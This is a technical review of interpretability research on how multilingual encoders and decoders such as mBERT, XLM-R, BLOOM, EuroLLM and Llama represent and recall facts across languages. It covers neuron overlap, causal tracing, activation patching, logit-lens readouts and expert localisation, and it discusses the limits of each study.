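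The Japanese results show how much splitting answers into several tokens matters. mBERT did far better on one-token Japanese answers than on Japanese answers overall. Its one-token score in Japanese matched its one-token score in Italian (15.27%), where it got 16.94% of all answers right. mBERT's vocabulary has a single token for only 126 of the Japanese answers, compared with 1,675 of the Italian ones. XLM-R's vocabulary has a single token for 244 of the Japanese answers. XLM-R's overall Japanese score is more than three times mBERT's, though the two models score about the same on one-token answers. The one-token score is an imperfect measure of knowledge, however, because words common enough to get their own token are probably also easier answers.

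Even on one-token answers, mBERT scored higher in Afrikaans (17.00%) than in Japanese, although Afrikaans had about a tenth as much training text. Token splitting therefore does not explain all the differences between languages. Zhao and colleagues wondered whether facts learned in other languages were helping in Afrikaans, and checked which languages shared correct answers. The overlap was greatest between neighbours such as Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. But mBERT can answer the same questions correctly in two languages because the names are spelled alike, or because mLAMA happens to contain the same triples for both. Finding out whether mBERT uses the same representation for both languages requires examining its internals.

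### The neurons behind a correct answer

For this, Zhao and colleagues used PROBELESS, a way of ranking neurons that Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, devised for grammar. To find neurons for grammatical number, for instance, one averages a model's activations over singular words and over plural words, and ranks the neurons by the gap between the averages:

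r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

Here q(z) is the average vector for words with the value z (such as "singular"), and the sum runs over all pairs of values. The method requires only averaging and sorting, with no trained classifier.

Zhao and colleagues identified each fact's active neurons separately in the 30 languages where mBERT was most accurate. They compared mBERT's activations at the masked position with those for other facts of the same relation that it also got right, averaging over the masks if an answer had several. They counted the neurons that deviated most as the fact's active neurons in that language.

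For the prompt "William Pitt the Younger used to work in ___", for example, English and German show similar patterns of active neurons in mBERT, while Indonesian and Malay share a different pattern. mBERT therefore appears to have at least two representations of the fact, each serving two languages. However, this comparison groups each layer's neurons into 16 bins, so two languages could activate the same bin through different neurons.

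To compare individual neurons, Zhao and colleagues took the top 50 for each fact in two languages and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 50 have x neurons in common, then

J = x / (100 − x)

The average overlap in neurons between two languages was 0.24, or roughly 19 of the 50 neurons. For English and Chinese it was 0.21, or about 17. Geographically close languages tended to share more correct answers but not more neurons, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that sharing depends largely on the particular fact. The model used similar neurons in English and Chinese for some facts about who developed a product, often where both languages write a name such as "Google" with the same tokens.

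Whether 19 shared neurons is a lot depends on how many were eligible, which the paper does not state. Two random lists of 50 from a pool of N neurons share 2,500/N on average. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 numbers in a token's vector at one layer, but Zhao and colleagues introduce their analysis with the MLP formula, which suggests that they used the MLP's hidden units.

| Possible pool in mBERT | Neurons | Expected in common by chance |
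|---|---|---|
| Token vector in one layer | 768 | 3.3 |
| Token vectors in all 12 layers | 9,216 | 0.3 |
| MLP neurons in all 12 layers | 36,864 | 0.07 |

The overlap is thus about six times what chance would produce even with the smallest pool, and nearly 300 times with the largest.

Chance is a weak baseline, though, because PROBELESS does not correct for how much a neuron normally varies, so a neuron with large swings can rank high for many unrelated facts. Antverg and Belinkov observed that it tends to pick neurons that the model also uses for other attributes. A better baseline would be the overlap between the English neurons for one fact and the Chinese neurons for a different one. Zhao and colleagues do not report this, but Xu, Li and Xiong (2023) make a similar comparison in *Language Representation Projection*. They used gradient attribution to choose 20 neurons per layer of mBERT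 for each relation, in English and in Chinese. The overlap between the two languages was 17.9% for the same relation and 11.5% for different relations, where chance would give less than 1%. Almost two-thirds of the overlap therefore appears even when the relations differ. If the same is true of the 19 neurons, the number that languages share because of the fact itself could be much smaller.

The other 31 neurons are equally weak evidence for separate copies, since Chen and colleagues found that even two English phrasings can differ that much in decoders. mLAMA has only one template per relation in each language, so it can't be used to measure how much two phrasings overlap in mBERT. For comparison, Antverg and Belinkov found that Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons for grammatical number in layer 7 of mBERT, against 13 expected by chance. Languages may share grammar more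 fully than facts, but the grammar result averages over many words for each grammatical value, while each fact is tested with only one question per language, and noise in that one measurement would lower the overlap.

A neuron can also be active without affecting the answer. Antverg and Belinkov tested this for grammar by changing the neurons they had found. Setting 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 to zero altered only 1% of mBERT's predictions. Shifting the same neurons towards the other gender altered 49%, and in 37% of all cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. Zhao and colleagues ran no such test on their neurons for facts, so their results show which neurons are unusually active but not whether those neurons affect mBERT's answers.

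### Facts missing from a language's Wikipedia

mBERT learned from Wikipedia alone, which makes it possible to check what it could have read in each language. Zhao and colleagues downloaded copies of Wikipedia from October and November 2018, around the time of mBERT's release. They kept the running text, dropped lists, tables and headers, and cut the rest into passages of at most 512 tokens, the most that mBERT could take in at once during training. If a fact's subject and object appeared in the same passage, they counted the fact as present.

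In 2025, Zhao and colleagues published a shorter version of the study with more detailed counts. On average across the 53 languages, about a fifth of mBERT's correct answers were facts that the search did not find in that language's Wikipedia. The share was 6% in English, 62% in Albanian and 76% in Afrikaans.

Many of these answers require no stored fact. Some share words with the question, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega". In others, a name suggests the answer, as in "The native language of Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean". Zhao and colleagues removed the first kind with a rule that detects shared text, and the second by setting aside five relations, such as citizenship and native language. On average, shared words accounted for 25.8% of the correct but absent facts and name cues for 22.0%. The remaining 52.2% are harder to guess, such as "Crime & Punishment originally aired on NBC".

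The remainder is thus about half of the absent facts, but only around a tenth of all correct answers. The team stressed in 2024 how limited transfer was, but in 2025 they took the 52.2% as a sign that mBERT does transfer facts, at least for some languages. Albanian has 364 facts in the remainder, more than English (352), although mBERT answers far fewer questions correctly in Albanian.

Even a tenth is probably too high. The team's examples of facts that are hard to guess include "Jean-Baptiste-Claude Chatelain was born in Paris", which appears for Catalan, Danish, Portuguese and Swedish. Paris is an obvious guess for a man with a French name, but place of birth is not among the five relations the team set aside. The Polish, Albanian and Chinese examples all state that someone is an actor, and "actor" could be the model's usual answer to questions about professions.

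The search also misses facts that are in the text. The Afrikaans example is that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, and it is hard to believe that no passage in the Afrikaans Wikipedia mentions both. The Cebuano example has the subject "Kuala Lumpur (estado)", a bracketed form that would rarely appear in running text. Inflected names and pronouns would cause more misses. The search can also count a fact as present when a passage contains both names but does not state the fact. Zhao and colleagues relied on the text search alone for their counts, and did not check whether the apparently transferred facts use the same neurons as in a language whose Wikipedia contains them.

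Some transfer between languages remains plausible, but these data cannot establish how much occurs. They also give no reason to expect that mBERT will usually retrieve a fact in one language if its training text stated that fact only in another.

### Shallow layers in low-resource languages

In the 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues also report that the neurons were more active in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and that more of them were in the shallow layers. They note that this contradicts earlier work, including Dai and colleagues' finding that the neurons for facts were mostly in the top layers of English BERT. They suggest this is because mBERT has not built up the same hierarchy of knowledge in languages with little text.

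The contradiction may be smaller than it sounds. Dai and colleagues studied only English, so a different pattern in Welsh or Cebuano would limit their finding without overturning it. The methods also differ, since gradient attribution favours layers near the output, while PROBELESS measures only how unusual the activations are.

The claim also has little support. The paper gives no figures by layer, its comparison leaves out the 23 languages with the lowest accuracy, and the 2025 version omits the claim. For now, it is a hint that the depth at which an encoder stores facts may vary by language, and a reason not to assume that the English pattern holds for all languages.

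### Projecting other languages onto English

Xu and colleagues took a more active approach. If mBERT holds a fact in English but fails to recall it in Chinese, perhaps making the Chinese question look more English inside the model would help. (Their "language-independent" neurons are the shared ones.)

They first ran about 10,000 sentences in each language through the model and averaged the vectors at every layer. The result is a language vector v, which captures what sentences in that language have in common at that layer. When the model then processes a question in language l, they swap the language vectors at layer i and swap them back at a later layer j:

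h′(i) = h(i) − v_l(i) + v_en(i)

h′(j) = h(j) − v_en(j) + v_l(j)

Between the two layers, the model works on an English-like version of the question. The second swap is meant to make the answer come out in the original language.

Average accuracy in languages other than English rose from 20.0% to 20.6% in mBERT and from 18.0% to 21.7% in the decoder BLOOM-560M. But mBERT had to pick the right answer from about 90 candidates on average, and BLOOM from at most 10, so BLOOM's larger gain is not good evidence of a difference between the two designs.

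The layers also differed by language, and Xu and colleagues report the best pair for each. They do not mention choosing the pair on one set of facts and testing it on another. mBERT's 12 layers allow 66 pairs and BLOOM's 24 allow 276, and picking the best of 66 results can produce a gain of 0.6 points by luck. For Indonesian, Polish, Vietnamese and several other languages, the best pair in mBERT was layers 1 and 2, so the question stayed English-like as briefly as possible. Chinese did best with layers 4 and 10, and Japanese with layers 3 and 11. On a second set of questions, accuracy in Japanese rose from 10.6% to 12.8%, which is more convincing than the average improvement.

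With the projection in place, the overlap between Chinese and English neurons grew from 17.9% to 18.5% for the same relation and from 11.5% to 11.9% for different relations. Most of the increase for the same relation therefore reflects a general move towards English rather than better access to particular facts.

The small gain in mBERT fits the view that many facts have separate representations, which an English-like question would not reach. A simpler explanation that fits equally well is that the model stores more facts than this method can retrieve, because adding one fixed vector per language is a crude form of translation, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

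### Alignment between languages at each depth

mBERT has no training objective that matches a sentence with its translation. As Wu (2022), in *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, points out, it surprisingly learns cross-lingual representations anyway. How closely these match across languages varies with depth, which should affect where a fact can be shared.

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested how consistently models recall facts across languages. They took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___" and replaced only the subject with its name in another language. They then converted the vectors at each layer into word probabilities and measured how well the top predictions for the mixed-language sentence agreed with those for the English one. The encoders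 they tested were XLM-R models with 0.3 to 10 billion parameters.

In the early layers, agreement was much lower for Arabic and Tamil names than for German and Indonesian ones. The gap narrowed at one layer, then widened again towards the output. Larger models did not reliably avoid this pattern. It suggests that "Paris" and its Tamil equivalent lead to similar predictions in part of the encoder, and that later layers partly lose this agreement. However, readouts from early layers are unreliable.

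In most of the encoders, however, the vectors for the two versions of a sentence became less similar up to the middle layers, even where the predictions were coming closer together. Whether the middle layers of an encoder are the most aligned therefore depends on whether one compares vectors or predictions.

Ai and colleagues also copied MLP activations from the all-English sentence into the mixed one, at four or five layers where the two differed noticeably. For XLM-R large, which has 24 layers, these included layers 19 and 20 for both Arabic and Tamil. The copying made predictions more consistent in the large model but not in the small one. This is some evidence that the MLPs contribute to the disagreement between languages, though the team chose the layers by hand and warns of possible side effects.

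Training a model to align languages mostly affects its upper-middle layers. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R base further on translated sentences in four language pairs, using seven combinations of training objectives. They measured distances between languages at layers 4, 8 and 12. The distances generally shrank at layer 8, while the changes at layers 4 and 12 were mixed. Sentence similarity mostly rose by less than 0.02, partly because some pairs were already close (Spanish and English started at about 0.98).

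Closer vectors did not reliably make the model better at using what it had learned in another language. One objective that pulled individual words together lowered sentence-classification accuracy by up to 20 percentage points when the rest of the model was frozen. An objective for whole sentences raised it by 10 to 15 points in the same setting. The tasks were topic classification and part-of-speech tagging, so the results don't directly test how languages share facts. But they show that a high similarity score at some layer is not enough to conclude that the model can use the same information there for both languages.

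The tokeniser also affects the depth at which languages converge. Ai and colleagues compared XLM-R base with XLM-V, a similar encoder whose vocabulary is more than three times as large (901,629 tokens instead of 250,002). Agreement between languages fell in the last layers of XLM-R base but rose in those of XLM-V. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained with different tokenisers. English and German first reached an alignment score of 0.90 at layer 13 with a tokeniser built for 419 languages, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with tokenisers built for 20, five and two languages respectively. Alignment rose with depth and then fell at the final layer. Two models with the same architecture can therefore align languages at different depths because their vocabularies differ.

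Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on the multilingual encoders released since 2025, such as EuroBERT and mmBERT. Veitsman and colleagues used XLM-R base in 2026 and list their reliance on a single encoder as a limitation. Zhao and colleagues plan to study generative models next. The newer encoders differ from mBERT and XLM-R in training text and number of layers, so they may not show the same overlap of 19 neurons or the bottleneck near the output.

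## How facts are recalled across languages inside multilingual decoders

To complete "The capital of Canada is", a decoder has to combine the subject, the relation and the output language at the last token, drawing on earlier words. Comparing prompts in different languages can show when each piece of information reaches that token and which steps the languages share. The neuron counts for mBERT did not show whether those neurons affected the answer. Much of the work on decoders tests for such effects by changing an internal state and checking whether the answer changes.

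### Causal tracing, activation patching and the logit lens

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose layers in GPT models, takes three runs. In the first, the model completes "The capital of Canada is" undisturbed, and the researchers save its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Canada", which makes "Ottawa" much less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but put one saved state back, such as the MLP's output at "Canada" in layer 5. The indirect effect of that state is

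IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Ottawa" from 0.60 to 0.05, and the restored state raises it to 0.35. The indirect effect is then 0.30. Comparing this effect across languages takes some care. Schut, Gal and Farquhar point out in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models tend to be more confident in some languages than in others, so removing the answer can take more noise in some languages.

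Activation patching copies an internal state from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. For example, the last token's vector from "The capital of France is" can be inserted at the same layer of "The language spoken in Germany is". If the model still answers "German", the vector did not yet contain anything that could change the answer. If it answers "Berlin", the vector contained the relation but not the country. If it answers "Paris", the vector contained the finished answer. Causal tracing is a type of activation patching that uses a damaged copy of the original prompt as the receiving prompt.

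The logit lens changes nothing inside the model. It takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the final vector into a word:

word = argmax softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, norm rescales it, and W gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Schut and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B with "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat was sailing smoothly on the"). The model continued with "eau", but vectors from earlier layers decoded to the English word "water". This kind of readout shows what a vector resembles, but showing that later layers use the information requires an intervention.

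### Where tracing finds recall in EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5

Causal tracing of the English model GPT-2 XL had found two important sites: the MLPs of the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, and the attention of the later layers at the last token of the prompt. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, first posted in 2024 and revised in June 2025, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues looked for these sites in multilingual models. They studied two decoders, XGLM-7.5B and EuroLLM-9B, as well as mT5, whose encoder reads a sentence with a blank and whose decoder writes the missing words. They restored about 12% of the layers at a time because neighbouring layers tend to add to the same effect.

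The early MLP site appeared in EuroLLM and mT5. In mT5 it covered every layer of the encoder, and the first token of the subject mattered almost as much as the last. XGLM had no early MLP site, even in English. XGLM and EuroLLM are both decoders, so left-to-right processing alone is not enough to produce an early site. The models also differ in training text, age and number of layers, and the study does not establish which of these differences matter.

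The late site appeared in all three models, but it involved MLPs as well as attention. Fierro and colleagues converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into a word and checked whether it matched the final answer. In the two decoder-only models, late MLPs often produced the answer. Because these MLPs might only have been repeating a word that attention had already extracted, the team counted the cases in which no earlier attention layer had produced it. For most languages, the MLPs did extract answers themselves. The exception was English, where attention did most of the extraction, as in GPT-2 XL. In mT5, the answer came mainly from the attention that links the decoder to the encoder, with peaks at layers 19 and 22.

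This suggests that the early MLPs are not the only components that matter for facts. ROME and MEMIT were based on tracing in English models, where the late MLPs seemed unimportant.

The team also blocked the last token from attending to chosen words, a few layers at a time. In all three models, blocking the subject did the most damage in the later layers. The other words, which include the relation, mattered in layers throughout the model. English GPT models had shown a clearer order, with the relation reaching the last token before the subject. Blocking attention could not show when the relation reached the last token in the multilingual models, so the team used patching next.

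Fierro and colleagues based these results only on facts that the models recalled correctly. That left EuroLLM with 2,332 facts in English and 42 in Japanese, and XGLM with 1,812 in English and 6 in Japanese. The researchers ran the tracing only on languages with enough facts.

### A patch from English into Spanish

In the most informative experiment, the two prompts have the same relation but different subjects and languages. The last token's vector comes from "France's capital is" and goes into "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). Spanish spells the two capitals "París" and "Berlín", so each possible answer has a different meaning:

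| Answer after the patch | What the English vector contained at that layer |
|---|---|
| Berlín | nothing that changes the answer, or only the relation, which both prompts share |
| Berlin | the relation and the output language, but not yet the answer |
| París | the answer, but not yet the output language |
| Paris | the answer in English |

When the receiving prompt was in Spanish, EuroLLM gave the correct city for that prompt, but in English ("Berlin"), in 34.2% of cases. It gave the English prompt's answer in Spanish ("París") in only 5.0%. With a Russian receiving prompt, the figures were 63.5% and 4.6%. The last token therefore tends to receive the output language before it receives the answer.

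The English prompt doesn't mention Germany, so to answer "Berlin" the model must have applied an English instruction, roughly "name the capital, in English", to a representation of Germany built from the Spanish word "Alemania". Fierro and colleagues conclude that subjects and relations are largely independent of language, while extracting the answer is specific to a language. They call the last token's vector a function vector because it acts as an instruction for the rest of the model.

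The patched vector could still carry the relation and the language together. To separate them, the team kept the subject and changed the relation, for instance by patching "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). The answer "París" means that the vector carried the new relation but not the language, while "French" means that it carried English but not the new relation. The table gives both results as percentages of the cases in which spelling distinguishes them.

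| Receiving language | XGLM: relation only | XGLM: language only | EuroLLM: relation only | EuroLLM: language only | mT5: relation only | mT5: language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18.0 | 3.7 | 41.7 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Russian | 64.8 | 4.1 | 61.7 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| Korean | 41.3 | 21.7 | 71.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| Arabic | 40.1 | 1.9 | 52.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Vietnamese | 9.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 12.3 |

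In the decoder-only models, information about the relation usually reaches the last token before information about the language. In mT5, both arrive at about the same time, between layers 15 and 21 of the decoder. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this is because mT5's encoder finishes before its decoder starts. Every decoder layer can use the same completed representation of the sentence, so the decoder doesn't need to collect the information in stages. In a decoder-only model, the earlier tokens' vectors are still changing from layer to layer, so the last token has to collect each piece of information as it becomes available.

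The order is less certain for some languages, such as Vietnamese, which shows no clear order in either decoder and whose EuroLLM figures come from only about 100 cases. Success also does not rise with closeness to English, since EuroLLM combined an English instruction with a Korean subject more often than with a Spanish one. The vector came from English in every experiment, so the results do not show whether a Korean instruction would work as well in a Russian sentence.

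### The switch to the output language

Because Fierro's team studied only correct answers, their work cannot show why a model that knows a fact in English gets it wrong in Chinese. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compared correct answers with such errors. They built KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and ended every question with the equivalent of "The answer is:". This puts the answer last in every language, which removes most of the word-order problem. They also checked the whole answer, because a wrong answer can start with the same token as the right one. When asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM-560M answered "South America", which in Chinese begins with the same token as "Antarctica".

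To find out what the last token's vector contains at each layer, they measured how similar it was for two prompts in different languages. The prompts asked for the same fact, for the same relation with a different subject (the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain), or for different relations. The model begins to distinguish relations at the layer where similarity drops for prompts with different relations but stays high for the others. It begins to distinguish answers at the later layer where similarity also drops for prompts with different subjects. Similarity drops last for prompts that ask for the same fact, when the vectors begin to differ by language.

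| Phase | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | BLOOM-560M (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | around layer 9 | around layer 9 |
| Object, in a common space | about layers 12 to 28 | about layers 15 to 19 |
| Output language | from about layer 28 | from about layer 19 |

The logit lens gave similar boundaries. In the object phase, the correct answer rose in the ranking in both the target language and English. At the switch, the English word dropped while the word in the target language kept rising.

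The phases occur in the same order in both models but at different depths. The object phase runs from about 38% to 88% of the way through the layers in Llama 2, but only from 63% to 79% in BLOOM.

Wang and colleagues note that Llama 2 usually treats the final colon as a separate token, so most prompts end in the same token whatever the language, and their vectors start out similar. The changes between the three comparisons are therefore better evidence than the peak similarity of about 0.8.

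When a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, the right answer usually became more likely in the middle layers, but the wrong one overtook it when the model switched to the other language. For example, when Llama 2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" appeared in its middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese name for Toronto.

Wang and colleagues tested this account by replacing the last layers with a single linear function. They fitted one function per language on 25 correctly answered questions per relation, starting from layer 30 in Llama 2 and layer 21 in BLOOM. Average accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% in Llama 2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning on a similar number of examples gave only 72.26% and 31.73%. The last few layers therefore cause some of the errors, but most of the wrong answers remained after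 they were replaced.

The choice of errors also favours this explanation. All of them concern facts that the model gets right in English, so finding the English answer inside the model is not surprising. The team reports average rankings and individual examples, so it is unclear how many of the errors begin at the switch.

Some errors begin before the model translates its answer. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which models recall facts through a mechanism centred on English and then translate the answer back. The two main faults were failing to engage this mechanism properly and mistranslating the answer. Correcting both with added vectors raised accuracy by over 35 percent for the weakest language. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that two interventions on how the subject appears in the prompt improved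 the ranking of the right answer, especially in the later layers. This implies that some errors start with a failure to recognise the subject.

In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) found the same failure at the switch in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter decoder trained mostly on English. For one Spanish question, the English word "London" ranked high in the late layers, but "Londres" did not. The team then trained the model with rewards for answering correctly in 12 languages at once. On KLAR questions, its accuracy in Arabic rose from 7.9% to 20.7%, and its average in ten languages left out of the training rose from 13.3% to 19.2%. The gains in these ten languages suggest that the model already stored some facts it could not output, though most of its answers in them were still wrong.

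*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled free-form answers from four larger models, Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick, and found that their factual answers still varied by language.

Chen and colleagues found that the neurons English and Chinese share in mGPT are mostly in the last one or two layers. This seems to contradict a late switch, but both can be true because vectors can become less similar overall while the two languages still share a few late neurons.

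### Whether the common space is English

Schut and colleagues had four large decoders write sentences in other languages, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared first. In Mandarin sentences, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya, the model trained on the most languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, whereas small grammatical words usually did not, at least in Aya and Llama 3.1.

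The readout alone might only show that English words are the nearest labels for abstract concepts, so the team also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a vector during generation. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in. If the space were equally close to every language, the language used to compute the vector should have made little difference.

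However, the languages that appear in a decoder's middle and upper layers depend on its training data. Wang and colleagues identified the languages of the ten top-ranked words at each layer. English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. In BLOOM, whose training text was 31.3% English, these layers contained a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages written in the Latin alphabet. The mixture was similar whatever the language of the question. The term "English-centred" therefore fits Llama 2 but not multilingual decoders in general.

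Work with cross-layer transcoders places less emphasis on English. These tools break a model's computation into parts that are easier to interpret, and can trace them across several layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that this work found early layers specific to the input language, middle layers shared across languages, and late layers specific to the output language. This order agrees with the patching results. The finding also shows why it is hard to tell whether a model works in English or in a shared space, since a shared space can still lie closer to one language.

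Training can also change how many neurons specialise in a language, meaning that they are active much more often in that language than in others. When von Rad and colleagues rewarded OLMo-2 for consistency across languages, the number of neurons specialised in English rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while the numbers for Bengali and Swahili fell by about a third. The team did not switch these neurons off to test their effect, and describes the evidence as correlational.

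### Neuron overlap as BLOOM trains

A model's languages come to share representations during training, so studying this process requires earlier versions of the model. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, examined versions of BLOOM saved at different points in training, with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. For grammatical features such as number and gender, they found the 50 most informative neurons in each language and measured the overlap between languages. In their study, a neuron is one of the numbers in a word's vector, not a hidden unit of an MLP.

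The researchers expected the overlap to grow steadily, but it did so only in the largest model, for which they had just four usable checkpoints. In the 560-million-parameter model, it fell almost to zero at step 600,000. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it collapsed at step 400,000 and later recovered. At these points, both models also got worse at tasks in English and at transferring tasks from English to other languages. The researchers acknowledge that a faulty checkpoint could explain this. The finished 560-million-parameter model does show overlap in the middle layers, so its drop was either brief or an error in the saved file.

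Across checkpoints and language pairs, more overlap correlated with better transfer (0.53 to 0.72). Some of this correlation comes from the collapsed checkpoints, which scored badly on everything. The study measured grammar, so it does not show that facts become shared in the same way.

In the fully trained BLOOM-560M, the overlap dropped sharply at the last layer for all 11 grammatical features, whereas earlier studies had found substantial overlap at the last layer of mBERT and XLM-R. Wang, Minervini and Ponti attribute the difference to the training objectives, because an encoder learns to reproduce words of its input and a decoder must predict a new one. The drop is consistent with BLOOM switching to the output language near its last layer.

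### Locating knowledge through disagreement between languages

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes it harder to find where facts are stored. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) looked for the experts involved in recall by comparing languages in which a model answers a question correctly with languages in which it answers wrongly. The experts it uses only when it answers correctly may be the ones that help it recall the fact.

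They studied GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 128 experts per layer and use eight of them for each token. The 783 questions were difficult, such as which species first made stone tools, and came in 12, 31 or 42 languages depending on the data set. GLM gave mixed results across languages on 482 questions and Qwen on 419. For each of these, the method, XICI, works as follows:

1. Record how much weight the router gives each expert, averaged over all tokens of the question and the answer.
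2. Leave out the first and last few layers, which mostly handle language, and about 5% of experts that are busy on many different questions.
3. Subtract each expert's average weight in that language, so that experts for Bengali, say, do not look like experts for a fact.
4. Use a rank test to find experts with more weight in the languages that succeeded, and keep up to 25 that also pass a minimum difference.

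The team then switched off the chosen experts and asked the question again in every language.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one expert found | 381 | 325 |
| Average number of experts found | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Right answers lost without these experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Right answers lost without another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Right answers lost without random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
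| Questions with no right answer left in any language | 69 | 38 |

The comparison with another question's experts is the most useful control, because it shows that the method does not simply find experts that every factual question needs. Different languages also provided a better contrast than different wordings. On one data set, GLM lost 34.5% of its right answers when the removed experts had been found with 11 English phrasings of each question, and 50.1% when they had been found with 31 languages.

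The experts were spread over the layers. GLM had slightly more of them in layers 26 to 40, but Qwen had no such trend, so among the layers the team searched, neither model has a narrow band that holds the facts. This weakens any general claim that decoders keep facts in their middle layers, at least for this design.

Because the averages include the tokens of the answer, an expert could score highly for processing the words "Homo habilis" once the model has started to write them. The controls do not rule this out, but leaving the answer tokens out of the averages would test it. An expert also contains many neurons, so two languages could use the same expert without using the same neurons.

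Removal worked much less well for questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that such facts are more robust, perhaps because the model can reach them by several routes. In support of this, switching experts off sometimes corrected a wrong answer. Making the router favour the chosen experts did not help the model answer in languages where it had failed. The team accepts that an expert may support some step of retrieval without storing the fact.

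### Recall and storage

This difficulty applies to patching and tracing in general, because they follow a fact through a single run after the model's weights have supplied it. They can show that Spanish and English reach interchangeable states, but the two languages could still have retrieved the fact from different weights. Suppose one set of neurons responds to "Canada" and another to its Hindi name, and both add the same vector for Ottawa to the residual stream. Every later state would look shared, even though the model stored the fact twice.

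Where recall happens also depends on which token one examines. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied the subject's tokens in English prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the subject's vectors at one layer and copied them into all the layers above, to find the earliest layer at which the model could still answer "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The last token of Llama 2, which also has 32 layers, enters its object phase only around layer 12. Each of these layers can reasonably be called the place where recall happens, but they correspond to different steps.

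Hochman and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject. They fed the other layers data from a different person, such as Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Nearly all facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. For more than 80% of facts in both models, a second set of layers also worked, and it usually ended much deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in places that tracing did not highlight. An edit may work by interrupting a necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. It is unclear whether the models use these alternative sets of layers without intervention.

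A more direct check on sharing is to compare the keys that different languages produce at an MLP. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B, using the ratio from the ROME formula, which is 1 when an edit carries over fully. The ratio peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. An English edit would therefore have little effect at the Hindi key, even if recall in the two languages later passes through similar states. But low ratios do not prove that the model stores a fact twice. As Verma and colleagues note, the layer that an editor changes is where the method writes, "not necessarily where a fact is stored".

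## Whether the architecture causes the difference

Chen and colleagues found mBERT's knowledge neurons mainly in its last layers and mGPT's at several depths. Beniwal and colleagues also reported different locations for facts in encoders and in decoders such as BLOOM. The attention pattern may explain these differences, but mBERT also differs from these decoders in training objective, number of layers, size, training text, tokeniser, position of the answer and sometimes fine-tuning, any of which could change the depth at which a fact appears to be stored.

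### Other differences between the models

The training objective is hard to separate from the attention pattern, because a model that can already see the next word learns nothing by predicting it. A decoder predicts the next word at every token. At "Canada", its last layers turn the vector into that prediction, so earlier layers probably have to retrieve any facts that later tokens will need. An encoder makes predictions mainly at masked tokens, so its vector for "Canada" could keep accumulating facts up to the last layer, which would make recall appear to happen in later layers.

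mBERT has 12 layers, while BLOOM-560M and mGPT have 24. If looking up a capital took eight layers in any model, it would end two-thirds of the way through mBERT but only one-third of the way through BLOOM. Causal tracing adds a problem of its own, because it usually restores about ten neighbouring layers at a time. Ten layers are 21% of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, 42% of the 24 in BLOOM-560M and 83% of the 12 in mBERT. The standard procedure could hardly tell early from late in mBERT.

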